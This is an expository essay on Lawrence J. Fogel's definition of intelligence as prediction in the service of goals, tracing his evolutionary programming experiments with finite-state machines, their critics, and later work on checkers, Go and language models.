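# Lawrence J. Fogel's definition of intelligence as prediction in the service of goals

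## Lawrence Fogel and his two-part definition of intelligence

Lawrence J. Fogel (1928–2007) was an American engineer who defined intelligent behavior as the combined ability to predict one's environment and to turn each prediction into a response that serves a goal. He developed the idea in the early 1960s, when other researchers in artificial intelligence were mostly modeling either the brain or human reasoning. In 1966 he published a book on it with Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*. The definition is not specific to humans, so an animal or a machine can also meet it.

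Fogel came to the question of intelligence through his work on pilots. According to *Dr. Lawrence J. Fogel*, a short biography from the American Society for Cybernetics, in 1956 he formulated a mathematical model of the human operator as one component of an aircraft's control system. The model included the operator's ability to anticipate. At Convair, a division of the aerospace company General Dynamics in San Diego, he began a program on displays that let a pilot "fly ahead" of the aircraft. He spent 1960–61 on leave at the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds research, where he had the idea of evolving intelligence inside a computer. In interviews for the San Diego Reader's 2002 article *La Jollan David Fogel invented Blondie*, Fogel recalled that his director thought the plan hopeless because the space of possibilities was too large for anyone to search. Fogel returned to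 General Dynamics in 1961 and developed the idea into his 1964 dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, "On the Organization of Intellect", and then into the book. His definition of intelligence fits a pilot who flies ahead of an aircraft, forecasting where it will be and moving the controls to suit where it ought to go.

### The working parts

Programmers of the time who wanted a machine to play checkers typically gave it heuristics, or rules of thumb, taken from good human players. Fogel wanted machines that found their own rules. He used finite-state machines, which Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1966) chose for simplicity in *Adaption of Evolutionary Programming to the Prediction of Solar Flares*, a report for NASA. A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states. It reads a symbol, emits a symbol and moves to its next state by fixed rules.

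Fogel's article "Inanimate Intellect Through Evolution" (Naval Research Reviews, 1967) uses the example of a man with three states: asleep, awake and panicked. When he is asleep, he ignores most stimuli, though a few wake him. When he is awake, he has a particular response to each stimulus, and some stimuli make him panic. He then behaves differently until he calms down or faints. The same noise can therefore produce three different reactions, depending on his state.

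Such a machine becomes a predictor when someone treats each output as a guess at the next input. The 1967 article describes a three-state machine that receives the sequence 1011100 and emits 0010111. Two of the first six outputs match the input that follows them, for a score of 33 percent. The seventh output, a 1, predicts a symbol that has not yet arrived.

Predictions can be scored with a payoff function instead of percent correct. A payoff function assigns a value to each response, depending on what the environment does next, and Fogel stressed that a more accurate prediction is not always worth more. Forecasters usually penalized a prediction by the square of its error, so near misses received small penalties. He thought this seldom fitted real situations. When a missile gets one shot, for example, it makes no difference how close the miss was. Payoffs can also be asymmetric. In one example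 from the NASA report, predicting a 0 correctly is worth more than predicting a 1 correctly, and mistaking a 0 for a 1 is penalized less than mistaking a 1 for a 0.

Evolutionary programming joins the two parts of the definition. As Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) describe it in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, a random change to a machine produces an offspring, the program scores both machines against the given goal, and the better one becomes the next parent.

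### The definition and its restatement

*Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* (1966) defines intelligent behavior on page 11 as a combination of two abilities. The first is to "predict one's environment", and the second is the "translation" of every prediction into a "suitable response", judged by "some objective." The quoted words are as transcribed in lecture slides on the book.

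The environment is whatever the system observes and must deal with. In Fogel's experiments it was a sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, but he did not think of it as passive. He complained in the 1967 article that conventional forecasting generally assumes the environment is independent of the predictor, which rules out an environment that includes an opponent playing against the predictor. Prediction means working out what comes next in that environment. The slides describe successful prediction as a prerequisite for intelligent behavior, but the system must also turn its forecast into a response. Whether that response is "suitable" depends entirely on the goal, and the definition allows any goal, since it requires only "some objective."

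Fogel worded the definition slightly differently in the article he wrote alone for Naval Research Reviews. There the second ability is selecting a suitable response in light of the prediction. The sentence doesn't mention the goal, but Fogel returns to it almost immediately when he discusses how serious different errors are. "Select" is arguably the better verb, since it implies that the system could have done something else.

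Fogel's son David, who worked with him and became a well-known researcher in the same field, usually gives another version and credits it to page 2 of the same book. In *Evolving Solutions that are Competitive with Humans*, he defines intelligence as a system's ability "to adapt its behavior to meet its goals in a range of environments." The wording is David's, but Lawrence expressed the same idea in the 1967 article. On the same page as the sentence about prediction, he described intelligence as a measure of an entity's ability to succeed with "a wide diversity of goals in a wide variety of environments."

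David's version differs in two ways. First, it doesn't mention prediction. A system may well adapt by forecasting, but the definition doesn't require it to, and an observer can apply the test by watching behavior alone. Prediction was already less distinct in Lawrence's programs. Fogel and colleagues remark that when a machine's outputs are actions, and each action is scored on its overall worth, there is no need to distinguish the prediction from its translation into a response. Second, David's definition is stricter, because it requires a system to adapt and to do so across a range of environments, while the sentence on page 11 refers to "one's environment", in the singular, and doesn't mention learning.

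In 1967 Lawrence also considered a much stricter criterion, that a machine is intelligent only if it discovers new techniques for solving problems that people have been unable to solve. He still liked the idea in 2002, when he told the San Diego Reader that real intelligence is the ability to solve "new problems in new ways". This would be too strict as a definition, because hardly any human has solved a problem that no one else could.

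### Four hard cases

A pocket calculator turns keystrokes into correct answers, which serve the user's goal. But it predicts nothing, so it doesn't meet the prediction part of Fogel's definition.

David Fogel considers Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, no more intelligent than a calculator or a hammer. It evaluated 200 million positions a second but could not have made the first move in a game of checkers. His verdict follows from his own definition, because Deep Blue neither adapted nor coped with a second environment. It does not follow from the sentence on page 11, because a chess program meets both halves of that definition within the narrow environment of chess. The program forecasts its environment by looking ahead through the opponent's possible replies, and it picks a move in light of an objective, which is to win. Denying that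 Deep Blue was intelligent therefore requires the clause about adaptation and range.

A thermostat comes closer than the calculator because it has something like a goal, the set temperature, and a response that serves it. But like the calculator, it does not predict. It reacts only to the current temperature. Its design relies on the forecast that turning on a heater will warm the room, but the engineer made that forecast once, and the thermostat cannot revise it. A model that learns how long the house takes to warm up, and starts the boiler at five so that the rooms are comfortable at seven, does predict. It meets the 1966 wording, though its environment consists of little more than a single number. This result looks absurd only if intelligence is all or nothing, and Lawrence's 1967 phrase, "a measure of an entity's ability", suggests that he thought of it as a matter of degree.

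A forecaster with no goal has the opposite defect, because it predicts but does not act on its predictions. Fogel considered this a serious defect for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*, a report for the US Army, he and his son call prediction and control essential aspects of the decision process (Fogel and Fogel, 1986).

A forecaster who must name a single outcome can hardly do without a goal. Suppose that the next reading will be 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. If all errors are equally bad, the best forecast is 0, which is right six times in ten. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best forecast is the average, 4, which is never right but has an expected penalty of 24, against 40 for a forecast of 0. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the payoff function differs. A forecaster who reports the probabilities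 and leaves the choice to someone else is a predictor without a goal. But Fogel's symbol-predicting machines each had to choose one symbol, and the experimenters had already set the penalty for each kind of mistake.

The two versions of the definition differ most over whether an evolving species is intelligent. David Fogel says it is. Frogs and insects have acquired camouflage, poison and mimicry, all of which serve the goal he calls "avoiding being someone else's lunch." No single frog invented any of these, so he argues that the intelligent organism is the evolving line of individuals. Lawrence defended the same view in 2002, as did David's brother Gary, a biologist, though Gary admitted that it was "a leap".

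On David's wording, the species qualifies as intelligent if survival counts as its goal. On the 1966 wording, it is hard to say where the prediction happens. Variation produces new forms without regard to future conditions, and selection keeps the ones that suited past conditions. One can call the surviving form an implicit prediction that the future will resemble the past, and the slides treat prediction as an "implicit intervening variable" once a program is judged by its responses. But then an observer is reading the prediction into the lineage, which has no explicit ability to predict.

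Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, raised a different objection, that evolution is too slow to count as intelligent. David Fogel replied that the rate of learning matters, not clock time. His father's programs are good evidence for this. By Lawrence's account in 1967, they ran through tens of thousands of generations in minutes, using the same cycle of mutation and selection that takes nature millennia. If clock time were decisive, the same process would be intelligent in a computer but unintelligent in nature. Minsky is still partly right about speed, because a forecast is useless after the event, and a lineage will die out if its surroundings change faster than it can adapt. Learning has to keep pace with the environment, so a slow learner can be fast enough if its environment also changes slowly.

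### Where the goals come from

Both versions of the definition need a goal, but neither specifies one. David Fogel defines deciding as allocating available resources when more than one allocation is possible, and he argues that it is pointless without a goal. He takes survival to be the primary goal of living things and their other goals to be means to it. He sets aside organisms that lack this goal as uninteresting from an evolutionary perspective. But selection would leave a world full of survivors even if no organism had ever aimed at surviving, so the record of evolution cannot by itself show that organisms have survival as a goal, as opposed to merely having survived.

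Goals are simpler to deal with in machines because the designer writes them down. In the NASA report, the goal is a table of costs or payoffs, and the program works toward whatever goal the table specifies. If the experimenter changes the table partway through a run, the machines that the program keeps gradually come to reflect the new goal.

Designers are an unreliable source of goals. In 2002 Lawrence Fogel complained that people oversimplify their own purposes. When asked what they want, they describe a golden future. When asked what they would settle for, they describe a silver one, then a copper one, and soon they are describing catastrophes, because goals are as much about what people want to avoid. He had asked F-16 pilots for their best fallback if a mission failed, and they told him that they talked about winning, not losing. On the drive home he devised what he called the Valuated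 State Space Approach, a way of writing down missions and purposes quantitatively. He later offered it to a Pentagon admiral, who turned him down, saying that nobody could score him if nobody knew his purpose.

The 1966 book ends by considering a machine whose goal is its own preservation. According to the slides' summary of the passage, goals consist of the various factors that lead toward self-preservation, and a creature can adjust its lesser goals to help itself survive only if it has a working model of itself that corresponds closely to reality. This follows from the definition, because a system that pursues a goal has to predict whatever affects that goal, and a machine's own condition affects its survival as much as anything outside it does. For example, a machine that misjudged its fuel would choose the wrong sub-goal even if it forecast the weather accurately.

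Fogel and his co-authors suggested that such machines might begin to display self-awareness, meaning that they could describe the essential features of their survival if someone asked. This definition concerns what a machine can report about itself and leaves open whether it experiences anything. They hoped the idea would lead to an understanding of human intellect and perhaps to inanimate machines that do the same things. Their own finite-state machines were far from self-aware in this sense. A machine that scored well survived into the next generation, but only because the experimenters had a rule for keeping it, and no symbol that a machine read or emitted stood for the machine itself.

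## How Fogel's programs turned predictions into responses

Fogel's programs ran on two time scales. Between one symbol from the environment and the next, the computer put a small population of finite-state machines through several quick rounds of mutation and selection. The best machine then predicted a symbol that none of them had seen. A full cycle went like this:

1. The program runs each machine over all the symbols seen so far. It compares each output with the symbol that actually came next, looks up the payoff and averages the payoffs. It may also subtract a small penalty for each state the machine has.
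2. It copies the machines and changes each copy in one of five ways: altering an output symbol, altering a transition between states, adding a state, deleting a state, or changing the state in which the machine starts.
3. It scores the copies on the same history and keeps the better half of parents and offspring together.
4. After a set number of rounds, the top machine reads the latest symbol and makes the real prediction.
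5. The true symbol arrives, the program adds it to the history, and the cycle starts again.

A machine's score for how well it fit past symbols decided whether it survived, but the experimenter mostly cared about how often the program predicted new symbols correctly. Fogel and colleagues found it useful to keep several machines instead of one in case the environment changed abruptly.

The usual test was a repeating cycle of twelve symbols, 101110011101. A machine needs at least eight states to predict it perfectly, because the cycle contains eight 1s and only the machine's state can distinguish one from another. In one 1986 run, Fogel and Fogel got a perfect eight-state machine by the 63rd prediction. They had penalized each machine 0.01 per state. Without such a penalty, machines can grow until they simply store the sequence, according to the slides *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated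 Evolution*.

### Predicting the primes

Fogel, Owens and Walsh created a harder environment by going through the whole numbers in order and writing 1 for each prime and 0 for every other number. The sequence begins 01101010001. It never settles into a repeating pattern, and the 1s gradually become rarer. The program ran ten rounds of mutation and selection before each prediction, again with a penalty of 0.01 per state.

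When each correct guess earned one point, the program shrank to a one-state machine that always output "not prime". David Fogel reports that it had scored 81.9 percent after 719 symbols. Always guessing "not prime" would have scored 82.2 percent, because 591 of the numbers from 1 to 719 are not prime. The program got about two fewer right, presumably because it had tried other guesses early on.

The experimenters then gave more points for correctly predicting rare events. A correct "prime" earned one point plus one for each nonprime in the run just before it, and a correct "not prime" earned one point plus one for each prime in the run just before it. After five nonprimes, a correct "prime" earned 6 points and a correct "not prime" earned 1. If *p* is the probability that the next number is prime, guessing "prime" then earns 6*p* points on average and guessing "not prime" earns 1 − *p*, so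 "prime" is the better guess when *p* exceeds 1/7.

In symbols 1 to 150, the program correctly identified 30 primes and missed 5, with 37 false alarms. From 151 to 547, it identified 65 and missed none, with 67 false alarms, so it predicted "prime" 132 times. The 396 numbers from 151 to 546 form 66 blocks of six, and each block contains exactly two numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3. That gives 132 such numbers, 65 of them prime. (547 is also prime, so the tally must stop just before it.) The program had almost certainly learned to rule out multiples of 2 and 3 and to call everything else prime. The slides also mention hints that it was starting to reject multiples of 5. The counts suggest it rejected few if any of these, because 27 of the 132 numbers are multiples of 5, and rejecting them all would have cut the false alarms to 40.

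About 49 percent of those 132 numbers are prime. If all correct guesses earn the same points, the best response to a 49 percent chance is narrowly "not prime". Under the rare-event payoffs, the same forecast calls for "prime" every time, because at least one nonprime comes just before each of these numbers, which lowers the threshold for guessing "prime" to 1/3 or less. Over this stretch the program made 67 errors, while a constant guess of "not prime" would have made 65. But by the rule above, the program scored 721 points, and the constant guess would have scored 396.

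### Noise

In 1986 Fogel and Fogel took the twelve-symbol cycle and flipped each symbol with probability 1/6, so even a machine that had learned the cycle exactly could expect to be right at most 83.3 percent of the time. After 196 predictions, the best of ten runs was about 65 percent correct and the worst about 50 percent. The average was rising slowly, and they thought it would probably reach 83.3 percent eventually.

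These results are weak. Two-thirds of the symbols in the clean cycle are 1s, and about 61 percent are still 1s after the flipping, so always guessing 1 would have easily beaten the worst run and come within a few points of the best.

The machines fitted past symbols much better than they predicted new ones. At times they fitted the past better than perfect knowledge of the cycle would have allowed, so they were fitting the noise as well as the signal. They also grew rapidly to the limit of 25 states. Fogel and Fogel attributed this to the all-or-none payoff, which counts a flipped symbol as much as a genuine one, especially in a binary alphabet. They then tried a four-symbol environment in which noise shifted each symbol by one or two places, and they gave partial credit for near misses. A machine that followed the true signal could then get some credit even when noise had moved the symbol.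 The payoff function therefore influences which forecasts a program learns to make, as well as what it does with them.

### Controlling an unknown system

Guessing the next prime number has no effect on it, but most environments respond to what a system does, and Fogel wanted his method to handle those too. Engineers call a system they want to control a "plant", and here the plant could be a machine, a computer program or a living organism whose inner workings nobody knows. First, the program evolves a finite-state machine that produces the same outputs as the plant when given the same inputs. The controller then searches this model for inputs that lead to the desired output and sends them to the real plant.

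Suppose the evolved model has two states, A and B. In A, an input of 0 produces a 0 and leaves the machine in A, while an input of 1 also produces a 0 but moves it to B. In B, an input of 0 produces a 1 and returns the machine to A. If the plant is in A and the goal is an output of 1, no single input will work, but according to the model, 1 followed by 0 will. The controller has to predict the result of each input it might choose, and it may have to accept a useless output now to get a useful one later.

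How well the program models its environment depends heavily on what it can observe. Fogel and colleagues had it predict the output of a four-symbol machine that was receiving random binary inputs. The program scored 51.5 percent after 160 predictions when it saw only the outputs, and 80 percent when it also saw the inputs. When they replaced the inputs it saw with an unrelated binary sequence, the score fell to 40.5 percent because the program was trying to extract information that the sequence didn't contain.

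Fogel and Fogel tested the identification half further in 1986. The program identified a plant with two symbols and two states by the second prediction, after thirty offspring. With two symbols and five states, it got 80 percent of the responses right over 254 predictions, compared with 50 percent by chance. With eight symbols and five states, it got 20 to 25 percent right, about twice the chance level. They were still planning to move from identification to control, which is demanding because a plan of several inputs can fail at any point. If a model is right 80 percent of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it will get all five steps of a plan right only 33 percent of the time.

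### Playing against an opponent

In a game, the opponent takes the place of the plant (the system being controlled), but has goals of its own. Burgin (1969), in *On Playing Two-Person Zero-Sum Games against Nonminimax Players*, used evolved finite-state machines to choose moves in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Burgin worked at Decision Science, Inc., the San Diego company that Fogel had founded with Owens and Walsh. A minimax player chooses moves that secure the best result it can guarantee against any opponent. The value of the game is the average payoff when both sides play this way. Against opponents who did not play minimax, the evolved machines earned significantly more than the value of the game.

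Matching pennies shows how this is possible. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. The minimax strategy is to choose at random with equal probability, and the value of the game is zero. If the opponent shows heads 60 percent of the time, the first player can win 0.2 points a round on average by always showing heads. If the opponent alternates, a machine that predicts the alternation wins every round. The first player gains nothing by predicting an opponent who chooses at random. Always showing heads is also risky because an opponent who notices can switch to tails, so the first player has to keep predicting.

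### Leaving the prediction implicit

A program can score moves in a game without requiring a forecast, and Fogel thought the same approach would work for any well-defined goal. The experimenter no longer has to decide which features of the environment are worth predicting, because machines that track the wrong ones lose.

An observer usually can't infer a machine's forecast from its response. Matching pennies is an exception, because showing heads is the right response to expecting heads. But after five nonprimes, calling "prime" is the best response to any probability of a prime above 1/7, so a machine that made that call could be forecasting that a prime was fairly unlikely or that it was certain. The one-state machine that always output "not prime" was right most of the time without distinguishing one number from another.

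The difference matters most when the goal changes. A system that keeps an explicit forecast, such as "49 percent likely to be prime", can switch its response from "not prime" to "prime" as soon as it receives the new payoffs, while a machine that stores only the response has to evolve again. Scoring responses alone is therefore a reasonable way to build a machine for one goal, but it sacrifices some of the flexibility that makes prediction useful as a separate ability.

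### Solomonoff and Lindsay

Ray Solomonoff, who had published a mathematical theory of induction in 1964, criticized Fogel's method in 1966 for having handled only simple problems and for penalizing complexity arbitrarily. In Solomonoff's theory, a hypothesis loses half its weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, so the length of the description determines the penalty. Fogel had no comparable reason for choosing a penalty of 0.01 per state.

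The prime experiment with equal payoffs shows how much the size of the penalty per state could matter. A machine can pick out numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 by counting in sixes, which takes six states. Over the first 719 numbers, it would have made 12 more correct guesses than a one-state machine that always guessed "not prime", a gain of 1.7 percentage points. But the penalty for its five extra states would have lowered its score by 5 points. With a penalty of 0.003 per state, it would have scored higher than the one-state machine, and the best machine would have been one that captured some structure in the primes.

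Some pressure toward small machines is still useful. Fogel and Fogel repeated one short pattern fifteen times, then switched to another and back. When an offspring had to beat its parent to survive, the machines stayed at three or four states and learned to predict five of the six symbols in the new pattern. When the program also kept offspring that equaled their parents, it learned the first pattern sooner, but the machines grew to 25 states and had great difficulty with the second. These results support penalizing larger machines, but they don't show how large the penalty should be.

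Solomonoff was right about the simple problems, and the finite-state machines were part of the trouble. The 1986 experiments included the sequence 101001000..., in which each run of 0s is one longer than the last. A person sees the rule almost at once, but a machine with a fixed number of states cannot count runs of unlimited length, and Fogel and Fogel expected theirs to end up predicting only 0s. In a later paper, Fogel, Angeline and Fogel let the machines evolve their own mutation settings, apparently with better results, but they too used two simple prediction problems.

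Robert Lindsay, another early researcher in artificial intelligence, objected in 1968 that Fogel was relying on random search. The mutations are random, but selection is not, and each offspring inherits most of its parent's structure. An eight-state machine with binary inputs and outputs has 16 rules, one for each pairing of a state and an input, and each rule has 16 possible settings. The twelve-symbol cycle uses 12 of the rules, and 8! × 1,680 of the 16¹² ways to set them give perfect prediction, or about one machine in 4.2 million. The 1986 run that found a perfect predictor tested 12,603 offspring. This comparison is rough and somewhat overstates evolution's advantage, because perfect predictors are more common among larger machines and because thirty earlier runs had found none.

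Fogel and Fogel also had some direct evidence that inheritance matters. They tried crossover, in which two machines exchange some of their states, and argued that it breaks the link between parent and offspring and makes evolution close to random search. The program did significantly better without crossover on an eight-symbol cycle, but crossover made almost no difference on the binary cycle.

All of these objections concern the method. The definition does not require mutation or finite-state machines, so a system that learned to predict in a different way could satisfy it equally well.

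Lindsay also criticized Fogel's claim to have mechanized the scientific method. The course slides *Evolutionary Programming* summarize the parallel: scientists produce a succession of models and test each against the evidence, so a program that does the same has turned induction into a routine procedure. In this parallel, an evolved machine is a hypothesis, a mutation revises it, and the next symbol tests it. Fogel and colleagues also devised a formal technique for translating a predictor machine into a set of hypotheses about how its environment works.

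The parallel holds for revising and testing hypotheses, but scientists also decide what to measure and which experiment to run next. In Fogel's experiments, people chose the alphabet and the payoffs, and in the 1986 identification tests they fed the plants random inputs. The program never chose an input to help it decide between two models. Lindsay's objection therefore bears more directly on the definition than the complaint about random search does. The 1966 phrase "predict one's environment" could mean forecasting whatever symbols arrive, as Fogel's machines did, or it could include seeking out observations that would improve the forecast.

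## Why Fogel rejected copying human behavior and programmed rules

In the early 1960s, most people who wanted to build intelligent machines based their designs on humans. Some modeled the brain, as Frank Rosenblatt did with the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that learned to classify patterns. Others modeled human reasoning. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded people thinking aloud as they solved logic problems, then compared the transcripts with the steps of their program, the General Problem Solver. A more practical group cared little about psychology and gave machines the heuristics of human experts. Even writers who admired Fogel defined the field by human abilities. Lindgren's 1960s article *Human Enhancement* calls simulated evolution a potentially powerful tool, yet it describes artificial intelligence as machines acquiring capacities "normally associated with the mentality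 of man."

Fogel had worked on modeling people himself. The American Society for Cybernetics' list of his publications includes a 1957 paper, "The Human Computer in Flight Control". In 1967, a year after the book on evolution, he published *Human Information Processing* and a co-translation of N. M. Amosov's *Modeling of Thinking and the Mind*. He evidently thought this work was worthwhile, but he objected to using people as the blueprint for an intelligent machine.

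### The argument, premise by premise

Fogel started from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. According to the slides *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, he and his co-authors added that humans appear to be very intelligent, but there is no reason to believe they are the most intelligent creatures that could exist. Copying human behavior also reproduces the results of intelligence without the process that made them. Fogel therefore proposed simulating that process, hoping it would solve problems in ways nobody had discovered.

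The premise about human limits is hard to dispute, but it only shows that human ability is an arbitrary final goal. Trying to match it could still be a good way to begin.

The premise about results and process is a stronger argument against heuristics than against models of the brain. Players learned the checkers rule "keep your back row guarded" by losing games, and a machine given the rule doesn't gain their ability to replace it if the game changes. But a faithful model of the brain would learn, because brains do, so the better objection to brain modeling in the 1960s was that nobody knew enough about the brain to copy it.

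The last step, from "evolution made intelligence" to "simulate evolution", is incomplete because evolution does not aim at intelligence. The slides mention species that survived by having more offspring or by hiding well, and a simulation that rewarded only survival might produce nothing more intelligent than those species. Fogel addressed this by scoring his machines on prediction or payoff, so the experimenter's goal favored intelligent behavior more directly than nature does.

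In return, evolution can find rules that no expert has put into words. Lindgren points out that the logic a program evolves may surprise its programmer. A heuristic an expert dictates to a programmer can still have surprising consequences, but the expert already knew the rule itself.

### People against the program

Fogel and his colleagues tested their evolutionary program against human subjects. Each person saw ten symbols at a time and had to predict the next one. The program consistently did better, according to *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*.

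One objection in the slides is that this comparison is unfair, since the machines adapt over many rounds while the humans stay the same. The reply is that the intelligence belongs to the whole process of mutation and selection, so no single machine should be compared with a person. It makes sense to judge the program as a whole process, but it is odd to describe the humans as unchanging, because people also learn from one guess to the next. The program's real advantage was that it could test many candidate rules against the past symbols without forgetting any of them, while a person looking at ten symbols had to do this in their head. Ten symbols are also fewer than one full cycle of the twelve-symbol pattern Fogel used in many other experiments, so if he used something similar here, his subjects never saw the pattern repeat within a single view.

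People are also bad at this kind of task for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. In guessing experiments from the 1950s onward, psychologists found that people often match the frequencies they see. If two-thirds of the symbols are 1s and the order is random, a person tends to guess 1 about two-thirds of the time and is right 56 percent of the time. A one-state machine that always outputs 1 is right 67 percent of the time, so a program can beat people at prediction without finding any structure. This supports Fogel's claim that people are not the best possible predictors, but only in the sense that a pocket calculator shows they are not the best possible at arithmetic.

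### Sixteen signals in four groups

The program did poorly in a second comparison with people. The experimenters designed sixteen signals in four groups of four and wrote each signal as a sequence in an eight-symbol alphabet. Signals in the same group had about the same number of peaks and valleys in about the same places. The program evolved machines to predict the next symbol of each signal, which repeated endlessly. It ran ten generations before each prediction, penalized errors according to their size, and did not penalize large machines. Most of the learning came early in the 400 predictions.

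Each evolved machine was then a description of its signal, and the experimenters wanted to know which descriptions were alike. Because the machines could be too complex to compare directly, they had each one predict the other fifteen signals, expecting it to do well on signals from its own group. Each machine predicted its own signal very well, but the scores on the other signals did not match the four groups.

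This failure is unsurprising given the design. Suppose one signal runs 1, 3, 5, 3 and another runs 2, 4, 6, 4. A person sees the same shape at two heights. A machine evolved on the first signal has never read a 2, a 4 or a 6, so selection has never tested its responses to them, and its predictions for the second signal are arbitrary. There was also no penalty for a machine's size, so selection did little to favor a simpler shape that related signals might share.

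The slides defend the program by saying that predictor machines recognize similarity differently from humans, and that nobody demands that they emulate human behavior. They attribute to Fogel the view that this very demand had held back artificial intelligence for thirty years. (He can't have written that in 1966, when the field was about ten years old.)

The defense is fair as a point about method, since a machine might sort signals correctly without detecting a peak. But here the experimenters had chosen the groups in advance, and according to the slides, no machine could classify the signals "in the desired manner." If the goal was to sort the signals as a person would, the system failed by Fogel's own definition.

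Selection rewarded each machine for predicting one signal, and each machine did so. The payoff function did not take groups into account. The experimenters could have rewarded a machine for predicting all four signals in a group and penalized it for predicting the other twelve. People would have had to specify which signals belonged together, but Fogel had no reason to object to that, because they would have supplied the goal and left the method to the machine.

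### When human judgment is the goal

Many useful tasks are like the signal experiment in this respect. Whether a recorded sound is "bat" or "pat" depends on what listeners hear, so a speech recognizer that groups sounds differently from them is wrong. Lindgren quotes R. L. Barron, an engineer who worked on self-adjusting aircraft controls and expected later versions to adapt to individual users. Barron wanted the controller to measure its performance from the user's automatic reactions, without asking for feedback. In that design, the user's reactions serve as the payoff function, and the controller can still find its own method of scoring well.

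Lawrence Fogel's argument in the 1960s was about how to build intelligent machines, and his son David extended it to how people test them. Alan Turing had proposed a test in 1950 in which a machine converses in writing with an interrogator who tries to tell it from a person. David objected that this test rewards imitating a human, which is different from being intelligent.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then choose which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators chose it 73 percent of the time, more often than the real people it competed with. The same model was chosen 36 percent of the time without that persona. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple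 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, 23 percent of the time, slightly more often than the much more capable GPT-4o, at 21 percent.

Under Fogel's definition, these scores would be a weak measure of intelligence. A few lines of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing what the model could predict or which other goals it could achieve. ELIZA also scored about the same as a model that could write working software. The test does measure part of what Fogel meant by intelligence, since a machine trying to convince an interrogator that it is human has to predict what will arouse suspicion and choose its replies accordingly. But this is one goal in one environment, and an unusual one because a machine can do better by hiding what it knows.

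### What expert rules save

Heuristics greatly reduce search, which mattered to programmers with slow computers. A problem with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion possible sequences. A rule of thumb that discards seven options at every step leaves 59,049, but it sometimes discards the right option. If it keeps the right one 95 percent of the time, independently at each step, the full solution survives only about 60 percent of the time. Fogel worried about the solutions that experts' rules exclude in this way.

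Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) gives evidence of what happens when a program changes rules with little guidance. His earlier program AM had discovered mathematical concepts by modifying small pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. This worked because Lisp and mathematics are closely related, so a small change to the code for a useful concept often produced another useful concept. When Lenat tried the same operations on heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

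Lenat responded with a better notation. In his next program, Eurisko, he split each heuristic, which had been one large block of code, into dozens of separate slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. The same simple changes now usually produced a meaningful new rule. But whenever Eurisko modified the code that controlled its own operation, it introduced a bug.

This is a difficulty for anyone who expects mutation and selection to work well in any medium. Fogel's programs avoided it because their human designer chose a good representation, the finite-state machine, which keeps most of its behavior when one transition changes. Lenat shared Fogel's wish for machines that find their own rules, but he started Eurisko with rules written by people and let it improve on them. In 1981 a fleet designed with Eurisko won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. Lenat had sifted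 the program's designs as it ran, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit, adding that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone.

### Checkers with and without experts

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that judged a position by adding up weighted features, such as control of the center. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and learned from play how much weight to give each. It could not invent new features. Samuel wanted it to, but he had found no satisfactory method.

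David Fogel saw this as the weakness of the whole tradition, and he saw the same weakness in Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine. Deep Blue recognized about 8,000 features of a position, and grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves, so much of its apparent understanding of chess came from them.

With Kumar Chellapilla, he tried to do without the experts. Newell had doubted that the result of a game contains enough information for a machine to learn from in any reasonable time. Chellapilla and Fogel (2001) used even less information in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*. They evolved neural networks that judged a position from the locations of the pieces and the difference between the two sides' piece counts. Each of fifteen networks produced one offspring with randomly altered weights. Every network then played five games against opponents drawn from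 the pool, earning 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss, and the fifteen with the highest totals survived. Selection used only these totals, not the results of individual games or the moves that led to them.

After 840 generations, which took about six months on a desktop computer, the best network played 165 games against people on a gaming website. It earned a rating of about 2,046, which put it in the expert class, just below master, and above 99.61 percent of the site's registered players.

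Chellapilla and Fogel did give the networks some help by supplying the piece count and a standard method of looking several moves ahead, and by wiring the first layer of each network to examine square sections of the board. The evolved part still mattered, because the best network beat a program that only counted pieces, both when the two looked equally far ahead and when they had equal computing time. Newell's doubt was misplaced, at least for checkers on a 1990s computer.

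Expert knowledge still produced the stronger player. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta built Chinook with hand-tuned features, a library of openings and a database of endgames, and it had been playing at world-championship level since the early 1990s.

The balance changed when *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compared two ways of training a similar neural network. One network learned to predict the moves of human experts. The other, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. The first remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This result strongly supports Fogel's argument, although AlphaGo Zero used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a single system according to its rewards, rather than an evolving population.

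Go is also unusually convenient for learning without human examples, because a computer can easily play millions of games and the rules determine who won. Most problems have no comparable simulator, and developers have gone back to human examples.

### Machines that start from human text

Developers first train a language model in the way Fogel advised against, by having it predict the next piece of text in mostly human writing. If copying people limited a machine to human ability, that limit should appear in language models.

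Even this first stage need not be limited to human ability, for two reasons. First, predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" may have started with the two primes and multiplied them, but a model that has read only "8,633 =" must find the factors. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Second, people make different mistakes, so a model that always picks the most likely action can avoid many of them. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it always chose the move it gave the highest probability. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such gain, so the effect has limits.

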